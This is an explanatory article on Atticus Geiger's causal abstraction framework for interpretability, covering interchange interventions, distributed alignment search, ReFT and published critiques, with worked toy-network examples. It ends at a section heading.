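# Atticus Geiger on causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability

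## Geiger's theory: an explanation must predict the effects of interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. Anyone who has the network's weights can recompute every number in it, but a list of billions of multiplications is not an explanation a person can follow. Researchers want a short algorithm over concepts people understand, and grounds for thinking that the network works that way. Causal abstraction is a theory of what those grounds must be. It treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models of the same process, and it counts the algorithm as faithful only if the algorithm correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internal states.

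Atticus Geiger has been applying this theory to neural networks since 2020. He studied symbolic systems and computer science at Stanford University and stayed for a doctorate in linguistics, which he finished in December 2023. His advisers were the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard, and one or both of them co-wrote most of the work described here. In October 2023 he founded the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R Group, a remote non-profit, with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later recommended $737,000 over two years for work led by Geiger, and Good Ventures dates that award to September 2024. More recently he has worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* presents his autumn 2025 lecture as one by its own team. In May 2026 the company published *The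 World Inside Neural Networks*, with Geiger as first author, and *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which he co-wrote with Bhalla, Fel and colleagues.

### Reading an activation and changing one

A network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. An activation is the list of numbers (a vector) that a layer computes for one position in the input. Researchers often study activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from an activation, such as whether a noun is singular. If a probe does well, the activation contains information about the property. But as Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) point out in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, probes show only that representations correlate with information, and cannot determine whether that information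 plays a causal role in the model's predictions.

One example is a task psychologists have long used, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation in one pair, same or different, is also the relation in the other. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed to. An obvious algorithm for the task first computes B1, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, and B2, which is the same for the second pair. It then computes C, which is 1 ("yes") if B1 and B2 agree. This algorithm is a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others, and one can ask what would happen if somebody set a variable by hand. Setting B2 to 1, for example, means replacing its rule with the value 1 and running the rest as before.

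Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a tiny network by hand to carry out this algorithm. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first layer has four hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so h1 and h2 are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it does not. The same holds for h3 and h4 with the second pair. The second layer uses the sums p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4 to compute ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The network then adds these four values with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and applies a last ReLU to get the output. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

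The paper's weight matrix shows the last two entries as 0.99, without the minus signs, but with those values the input (1,0,1,0), in which both pairs differ, would give 1.98 and the wrong answer "no". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the two terms in its formula for a larger version of the network. In that version the objects are shapes with arbitrary numerical codes, so two mismatched pairs can differ by unequal amounts, and the subtraction keeps that inequality from producing a false "no".

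An interchange intervention tests the claim that the network computes B2 in the units h3 and h4. Researchers run the network on a base input, but set h3 and h4 to the values they take on a different input, called the source. They also run the algorithm on the base input, with B2 set to the value it takes on the source input.

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1,1,1,0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
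| Source input (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base input, with h3 and h4 from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, B1 is 1 on the base and B2 is 1 on the source. They agree, so the algorithm predicts "yes", and the network outputs "yes". Both ordinary runs ended in "no", so the new answer cannot have been copied from the source. It comes from combining one fact about the base with another about the source, as the algorithm's last step does.

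Suppose we set the last two output weights to zero. The network still answers every input of 0s and 1s correctly, because |p − q| suffices. The second-layer unit that holds q still equals 1 exactly when the second pair differs, so a probe on it would score 100%. But changing that unit can no longer alter the output. The probe would miss this, while an interchange intervention on the unit would reveal it.

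One successful swap is weak evidence, however, because a false claim can pass by luck. Under the false claim that B2 is in h1 and h2, swapping those two units between the same base and source also gives "yes". But with (1,1,1,1) as the source, the swap gives "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes". Geiger and his co-authors therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Over all 256 pairings of base and source, swaps for B2 have an IIA of 100% under the correct claim and 50%, no better than guessing, under the false one.

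The test also bears on an old philosophical question about when an internal state represents something. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first criterion, but an intervention can test the other two. For example, if the second pair matches and we force B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the pair and causes a wrong answer.

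### The first tests, on natural language inference

Geiger's early experiments concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied a narrow part of this task, how negation reverses entailment between words. Flowers are plants, so "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. The researchers made 2,678 such sentence pairs by hand from the existing SNLI dataset, replacing one noun with a broader or narrower one. In 1,202 pairs, the replaced noun was in the scope of "not".

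They then tried four models, including BERT, a transformer language model further trained on SNLI. It scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT was making a very consistent mistake. It got the relation between the nouns right but ignored the "not". This was largely because only 38 examples in the training data had negation in both sentences. After fine-tuning on some of the negated pairs, BERT reached 90.0% on others whose nouns it had never seen under negation, and it still scored 90.5% on SNLI. Another model, ESIM, did better on the negated pairs (96.2%) but fell from 87.9% to 56.9% on SNLI.

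Geiger and his coauthors considered this weak evidence that BERT had learned the rule, because no formal relationship connects solving a generalisation task with having any particular internal structure. So they wrote the rule down as an algorithm with one intermediate variable, *lexrel*, which stores the relation between the two nouns. If the sentences contain "not", the algorithm reverses *lexrel*; otherwise it returns *lexrel* unchanged. Probes on BERT gave results consistent with the algorithm. Interventions went further and showed that the model's causal behaviour mirrored the algorithm's, but only on subsets of the data, and the paper's title includes the word "partially".

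A second study, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts, NeurIPS 2021), moved to sentences with several quantifiers ("every", "some", "no"). The target was a tree-shaped algorithm with many intermediate variables. A BERT-based model implemented parts of the tree, while a simpler baseline showed no such structure. Both studies ended with partial matches, so a theory that recognised only perfect ones would have described little of what they found.

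### The general condition

The theory in its mature form appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, in the paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. Its central condition, which goes back to work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, is called exact transformation. Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). Let i be an intervention on L, and write L_i for the network after that intervention. Run(L_i) is then the full list of values that all the network's variables take. Two maps connect the levels. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

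τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, there are two routes from a change in the network to a state of the algorithm, and they must end in the same place. One can change the network, run it and translate the result. Or one can translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run that. In the example above, i sets h3 and h4 to 0 and ω(i) sets B2 to 1. (The journal paper writes "Solve" for "Run", because it also allows models with causal loops, which may have several solutions or none.)

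Exact transformation alone places very few limits on how the two models line up. Constructive abstraction is the special case in which each variable of the algorithm has its own, non-overlapping cluster of variables in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such alignment breaks down into three operations, which together reduce the toy network to the algorithm. Marginalisation drops variables, here the whole second layer. Variable merge joins h1 and h2 into one variable. Value merge then collapses that variable's values, so that (1,0) and (0,1) both become "different" and (0,0) becomes "same".

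In trained networks, a single neuron usually helps represent several concepts, so no clustering of neurons will isolate one of them. The theory therefore allows a step before clustering, called translation, which re-describes the network in new variables. The re-description must be one-to-one so that no information is lost. The paper's simplest example is a network that computes "X1 and X2" but stores the two values in a pair of neurons whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees. Intervening on either neuron disturbs both values, but rotating the axes back gives each value its own coordinate. Distributed alignment search learns rotations of this kind from data.

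Changing a coordinate in the new description generally means changing many neurons at once, in a way that depends on what they were computing. The paper therefore uses a broader idea of intervention than fixing a variable at a value, and sets two requirements for these broader interventions to isolate a part of the system. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two interventions target the same variable, the later one must cancel the earlier. Setting individual digits of a number meets both requirements. The tens and units digits can be set in either order, and they behave like separate variables even though the number is a single variable.

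The translation does not have to be a rotation. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of their activations, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues left it out of the theory because they worried that it was too restrictive. Geiger's later work gives some support to that worry. In the May 2026 post from Goodfire, he and his co-authors trained a small model to predict video frames of a car in a valley and found that the car's position lay along a curve in activation space. Moving an activation along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled frames and sometimes made the car jump to another place.

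Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They present this only as a necessary condition because, with no limit on the translation, nearly every network would meet it for nearly every algorithm.

### Degrees of faithfulness, and other methods

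Exact transformation either holds or fails, so for real networks the paper offers a graded version. The experimenter chooses a measure of similarity between the state the network reaches and the state the algorithm predicts, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarize the results. IIA is one such set of choices, which scores 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Researchers still use it this way; Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes IIA as a graded faithfulness metric. The choice of distribution deserves more attention than it usually gets, because in the toy network the false claim about h1 and h2 could get a perfect score if the experimenter drew only pairs of inputs for which it happens to predict the right output.

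Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues claim that these ideas let them describe most of mechanistic interpretability in one language. Activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another, is typically an interchange intervention. Ablation, in which they delete or scramble an activation, corresponds to an algorithm with a single on-off variable for "deleted". Ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept but not how, because the algorithm has no variable for the concept's values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list. It would count as an exact translation if it rebuilt the activation perfectly, but in practice it never does, so the translation is only approximate. Steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it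 runs, also counts as intervention. Geiger and colleagues expect it to work best where researchers know which components hold which variables.

I think this unification is valuable for the comparisons it allows, since it does not by itself make any of these methods more reliable.

Causal scrubbing, a test that researchers at Redwood Research developed around the same time, is the loosest fit. It too starts from a proposed algorithm and swaps activations between inputs, but it makes only swaps that should leave the algorithm's variables unchanged, and checks whether the network keeps its performance. In the toy network, replacing h3 and h4 on the base (1,1,1,0) with their values from (0,0,0,1), where the second pair also differs, leaves the output at 0.01, as it should. Geiger's test also makes swaps that should change the answer, and checks whether it changes as predicted.

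Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, showed that causal scrubbing and Geiger's test accept different hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis with one variable for every part of the network, each merely storing everything that came into it, explains nothing. Causal scrubbing always accepts this hypothesis, because it treats all information as relevant everywhere and so permits no swaps, which means the test cannot fail, but Geiger's test can reject it. In other cases causal scrubbing is stricter. It gives each path from input to output its own copy of the units along it, so it can mix more inputs in a single run and catch failures that ordinary interchange interventions never produce. Its scoring is more lenient, however, because it compares average performance, where errors on different inputs can cancel,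 while IIA checks each case.

Their comparison revealed a weakness that both tests share. The condition τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) covers every variable of the algorithm, but in practice both tests check only the output. If a network always gives the same answer, any algorithm that always gives that answer will pass, whatever its intermediate steps. An IIA of 100% therefore does not establish that an algorithm with several intermediate variables is a causal abstraction of the network.

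## Distributed alignment search and the methods built on it

The hand-built network holds B2 in h3 and h4 because its designers put it there. In a trained network, researchers don't know where a variable is, or whether the network has it at all, so they must search before they can test. Until 2023 they did this by assigning each variable to a group of neurons, measuring the IIA and moving on to the next group. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, identified two problems with this approach. A large network has too many groups to try, and the right group may not exist, since a single neuron can help represent several variables.

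The network with tilted axes, which computes "X1 and X2", shows what goes wrong. Its two neurons hold

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It answers all four possible inputs correctly. Now take (0,1) as the base and give h1 the value it has on the source (1,1), which is 0.60. If h1 held X1, both variables would now be true and the network should output "true". But h1 + h2 is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". With the axes rotated back, swapping a single coordinate gives the predicted answer every time. The algorithm was a correct description all along, and the failed test only showed that single neurons were the wrong place to look.

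### How the search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation as follows:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number k of coordinates for the variable to occupy.
2. The computer runs the network on a base and a source input and multiplies both activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.
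3. It copies k of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, undoes the rotation, and lets the network finish its run.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap, and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the error.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat over many pairs of inputs. Training changes only R, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Gradient descent can't optimize IIA directly because IIA only counts right and wrong outputs. Geiger and his co-authors instead minimize cross-entropy, a standard measure that is higher when the network gives less probability to the answer the algorithm predicts.

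If R now stands for just the k rows that matter, the new activation is

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where b is the base activation and s the source activation. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the base is (3,1), the source is (0,2), and the variable lies along the direction (1,1)/√2. The base's coordinate on that direction is (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and the source's is (0 + 2)/√2 ≈ 1.41. The difference is −√2, which Rᵀ turns back into the vector (−1,−1), and adding this to the base gives (2,0). The result has the source's value, 1.41, along (1,1)/√2. Along the perpendicular direction, (1,−1)/√2, it keeps the base's value of (3 − 1)/√2. Swapping one neuron would have produced (0,1) or (3,2), and neither of these has the right value on either direction.

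Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the same-or-different task, using small networks that they had trained rather than built by hand. Each object was a random vector, and the networks had perfect accuracy even on vectors that were not in their training data. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 8 coordinates for each of the two variables, and 0.88 with one coordinate for each. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-aligned arrangement closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they show what the method can find more than how reliably it finds it.

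A high IIA also does not show exactly what the subspace contains. The researchers therefore checked whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" contained a smaller one that stored the first object's identity. They found none (IIA about 0.5, which is chance), so the network had kept the relation and discarded the objects' identities. They then returned to the negation task and ran the same check on a BERT model fine-tuned until it made no mistakes. DAS found subspaces for negation and for *lexrel*, the relation between the two nouns, with an IIA of 1.00. But the *lexrel* subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each noun's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so it stored the two nouns rather than the relation between them.

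A further check used untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because the wider layer had more accidental structure to exploit. Large language models have very wide layers, so this result matters for all the work described below.

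### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

With DAS, the researcher still has to choose k. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, this could in principle mean repeating the search for every k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to swap in. The weights fall off smoothly at a boundary whose position is learned, and training gradually sharpens the boundary until every weight is either 0 or 1.

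They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, then new and now long outdated. They prompted Alpaca to say "yes" only if an amount fell between two dollar limits. With limits of 1.30 and 8.55, for example, the answer is "yes" for 3.50 and "no" for 9.50. Alpaca got 85% right. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so that nobody looking only at Alpaca's answers could favour one for solving the task better.

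| Algorithm | What it stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both limits, as a single value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

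The two algorithms that check limits did clearly better. Their IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than the one it reached on its own. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the activation space.

Results on changed prompts are better evidence. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for "left boundary" with the limits fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then tested the same rotation with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the first limits and 0.95 with the second. For "left and right boundary", the IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". When they repeated the whole procedure on a model of the same design with random weights, the IIA was as high as 0.69, close to what the two worse-fitting algorithms had scored on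 Alpaca, but it fell to zero on every changed prompt. A good score on one set of prompts can therefore be an accident of a wide network, and transfer to other prompts rules this out.

Even on a trained model, a middling score gives little information about where an algorithm fails to describe the model. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. They then sorted the inputs by which pairs could be swapped successfully. The swaps worked among inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. The subspace tracked C, and the 0.78 was an average over all cases, including those where C alone doesn't determine the answer.

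### What interventions have found since

The most detailed algorithm that Geiger and his co-authors have traced in a large model tracks what characters in a story believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does. The researchers swapped whole activations rather than using DAS, then used a learned mask to narrow the swaps to some of the activations' main directions of variation. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

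Their proposed algorithm labels every character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", the model stores the labels for Bob and the bottle next to the label "first drink". To answer a question, it looks up the labels for the character and object mentioned, finds where in the story it stored those two labels together, and fetches the drink label from there. A second step uses the drink label to fetch the word. The researchers call each step a lookback. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of information. One copy, the address, sits beside content the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the place where the model needs that content. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in the text, then matches the pointer to the address and brings the content forward.

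The clearest evidence comes from swaps at the last position before the answer. In the base story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the source story, it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Swapping the activation at any layer after 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the activation already held the answer itself. But swapping it anywhere between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink in the base story but the right answer in neither. The activation at those layers must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the base story. The swap in the toy network gave the same kind of evidence.

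A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Swapping the activations of that sentence changed the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer did so only after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to swap both together to change the answer, which fits the idea that a pointer and an address must match. They could not establish what this lookback fetches, though they suspect it is the label of the character being watched.

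Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the lookbacks appeared at similar layers of the Llama-3-70B model but in different subspaces. The algorithm may therefore be general even though a subspace found on one set of stories does not transfer to another.

Two characters and two drinks also make a very short list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in nine models that position works well only near the start and end of longer lists. In the middle, the models also rely on the word in the question and on a direct pointer to the answer. For one model given lists of twenty, an algorithm combining all three produced output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, compared with 0.44 for position alone. DAS itself is still in use. Feucht, Haklay and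 colleagues (2026) used it in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

DAS took its training objective from an older method, interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). In that method, researchers decide in advance which neurons should hold which variable, then train the network's weights until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. DAS instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the alignment.

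Their smallest example is another network for "X1 and X2", with

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2, h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

and the output "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1. It gets every input right, but only just: (1,1) gives 1.05, and without the small contributions of 0.05 it would fall short. Take (1,0) as the base and give h2 its value from (0,1). The algorithm now has two true variables and predicts "true", but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single training update on one swap raised this to 100% without changing any of the ordinary answers.

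If the training loss reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment, at least for each trained variable individually. In practice the loss does not reach zero, so Geiger and colleagues tested whether the training helps on three tasks. In one, the network sees a grid of four handwritten digits and must report one of them, with the top-left digit determining which of the other three it should be. The algorithm has a variable for each digit, so the training pushes the network to recognise the digits separately before it chooses among them. The other two tasks were following navigation commands in a grid world and natural language inference. On all three, the method led to better generalisation to new combinations and higher IIA than data augmentation and multi-task training based on the same algorithms. It has since found some use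 outside language and vision, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which concerns patients with type 1 diabetes. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on PyTorch models, supports this kind of training as well as ordinary swaps.

The method is limited as a tool for explanation because it reveals nothing about how the network worked before retraining. It also requires permission to retrain the network and an algorithm worth imposing on it.

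### ReFT: learning an edit in place of new weights

Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by changing its weights. Because changing all of them is expensive, many developers use LoRA, which trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. In *ReFT* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and their co-authors left the weights alone and trained an edit to the activations. Their main version, LoReFT, takes the DAS formula and removes the source input:

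Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the model's activation at some position, a vector of d numbers. R has r perpendicular rows of length 1, which define a small subspace, and Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in that subspace. Wh + b gives the new coordinates, where W is a learned matrix and b is a learned vector of r numbers. Rᵀ turns the difference between the new and current coordinates into a change to the full activation. DAS gets the new coordinates by running the network on a source input, whereas LoReFT learns to produce coordinates that make the right answer more likely. If Wh + b were 1.41 in the two-number example, LoReFT would make the same edit, from (3,1) to (2,0).

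LoReFT applies the edit in selected layers, at a few positions at the start and end of the prompt. It trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

| Task and model | LoRA score | LoReFT score | LoRA parameters | LoReFT parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 0.826% | 0.031% |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 0.700% | 0.026% |
| Following instructions, Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 0.125% | 0.004% |
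| Language understanding, RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 | 0.239% | 0.015% |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 0.225% | 0.014% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 0.826% | 0.031% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 0.670% | 0.025% |

(Parameters are a percentage of the base model's. The scores for following instructions are win rates against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as judge, and the rest are average accuracies.)

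LoReFT did worse on arithmetic. The gap was largest on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the 7B model scored 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA. The researchers think this is because these tasks require long written reasoning, and the effect of an edit to the prompt weakens as the answer gets longer. LoReFT also adds a little computation every time the model runs, whereas LoRA adds none once its matrices are merged into the weights.

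The wins should also be treated with some caution, because the LoRA scores come from earlier papers, not from new runs under the same conditions. On commonsense tasks with Llama-3 8B, LoReFT leads LoRA by 5.8 points, but it leads DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that scored 85.2, by only 1.4. Later researchers have built on the method. *HEFT* (2025) describes FedReFT, a version for federated learning, where many parties train a model without pooling their data, and CS-ReFT, which tries to stop edits for different skills from interfering with one another. These extensions do not show that LoReFT still beats a well-tuned LoRA on newer models.

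LoReFT's creators took its success as a sign that small subspaces can control much of a model's behaviour, and as a challenge to work that interprets neurons one at a time. But they also allowed that the edits may work by creating new causal pathways in the model or strengthening weak ones. If so, a learned subspace can be useful for controlling a model even if the model wasn't using it before the edit. Critics have likewise questioned whether models use the subspaces that DAS finds.

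## Whether a successful intervention shows what the network computes

When DAS reaches a high IIA, researchers know that swapping the activations in a certain subspace changes the output as their algorithm predicts. They usually also want to conclude that the network stores the variable in that subspace and uses it. Critics have built cases in which the swaps succeed but this conclusion looks wrong. All of these cases rely on the search being free to choose the alignment map, which matches parts of the activations to variables.

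### Swaps that activate a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3

The network returns x. Its output does not depend on h1. Changing h2 would affect the output, but h2 is 0 on every input, so it is called dormant. The signal travels through h3, and swapping in the value of h3 from the source input makes the network return the source's value, as expected.

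Swapping along (1,1,0)/√2, the direction halfway between h1 and h2, has the same effect. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden units are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). Giving the base the source's coordinate on that direction changes its hidden units to (3,2,1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The two coordinates differ only because of h1, which the output ignores. The swap moves part of that difference into h2, raising it from 0 to 2, a value that no input produces.

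Makelov and his co-authors tested whether DAS does this in a language model, using GPT-2 Small and a task called indirect object identification. After a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and his co-authors looked for a direction that held the signal in the feed-forward block (MLP) of layer 8, which seemed to contribute almost nothing. They also looked in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs, where the signal should be.

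| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(The preference is the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

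Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction in the block's null space, the set of directions that don't affect its output. The null space is large because the block's last matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, and so ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect directions like the swapped one in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal. They think the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

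The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, however, so it failed by IIA's standard. Makelov and his co-authors prefer the log-odds measure because several components often share a signal, and three components with an effect this large would reliably flip the answer. That is a fair reason to worry about small effects, but the experiment does not show DAS producing a high IIA from an unused block.

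Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the definition of an illusion and show that it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise the point about null spaces by noting that an earlier layer may represent a variable faithfully along a direction that overlaps with what later layers ignore, so using the null space is not a fault in itself.

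The three-unit network shows this. On the base input, the coordinate along (1,1,0)/√2 is 1/√2. The output weights that direction by √2, so it accounts for the whole output of 1, and the perpendicular directions contribute a total of zero. Makelov and his co-authors concede that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction the faithful one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. So the disagreement is partly about whether the boundaries between a network's components are real or only a convenient way to draw the diagram. It was a friendly disagreement, as Geiger is a co-author of the version of Makelov's paper published at ICLR 2024.

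Researchers can use the table for an easy check, whichever definition is right. If one direction in a component has a large effect and the whole component has none, they need further evidence before saying that the component holds the variable.

### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

DAS considers only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one re-description of a layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is too generous. With no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a perfect match for every network that meets five conditions:

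1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof uses a map complicated enough to run the algorithm itself. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into an activation. Some activation leads to the output that the algorithm gives after the same swap, so the map can use that one. Sutter and his co-authors call this an extreme form of overfitting, as it requires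 perfect information about the network and its activations.

They then tried to learn such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks. On the same-or-different task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, as Geiger's group had found. With the non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the network appeared to keep its variables depended on the choice of map. The IIA still exceeded 80% in networks with random weights.

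The experiments on indirect object identification used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable was the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so they fail the fifth condition and the theorem does not cover them.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. One of the algorithms for the same-or-different task only stored the first object, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and his co-authors suspect that their reversible networks were too small.

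The training history of the largest model gives some reason to prefer linear maps. The model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map fitted it almost perfectly before and after that point, whereas the IIA of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The researchers found this suggestive but could not turn it into a principled argument for linearity. The choice remains difficult because a linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while a non-linear one may find variables that it doesn't use.

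Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

### Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply

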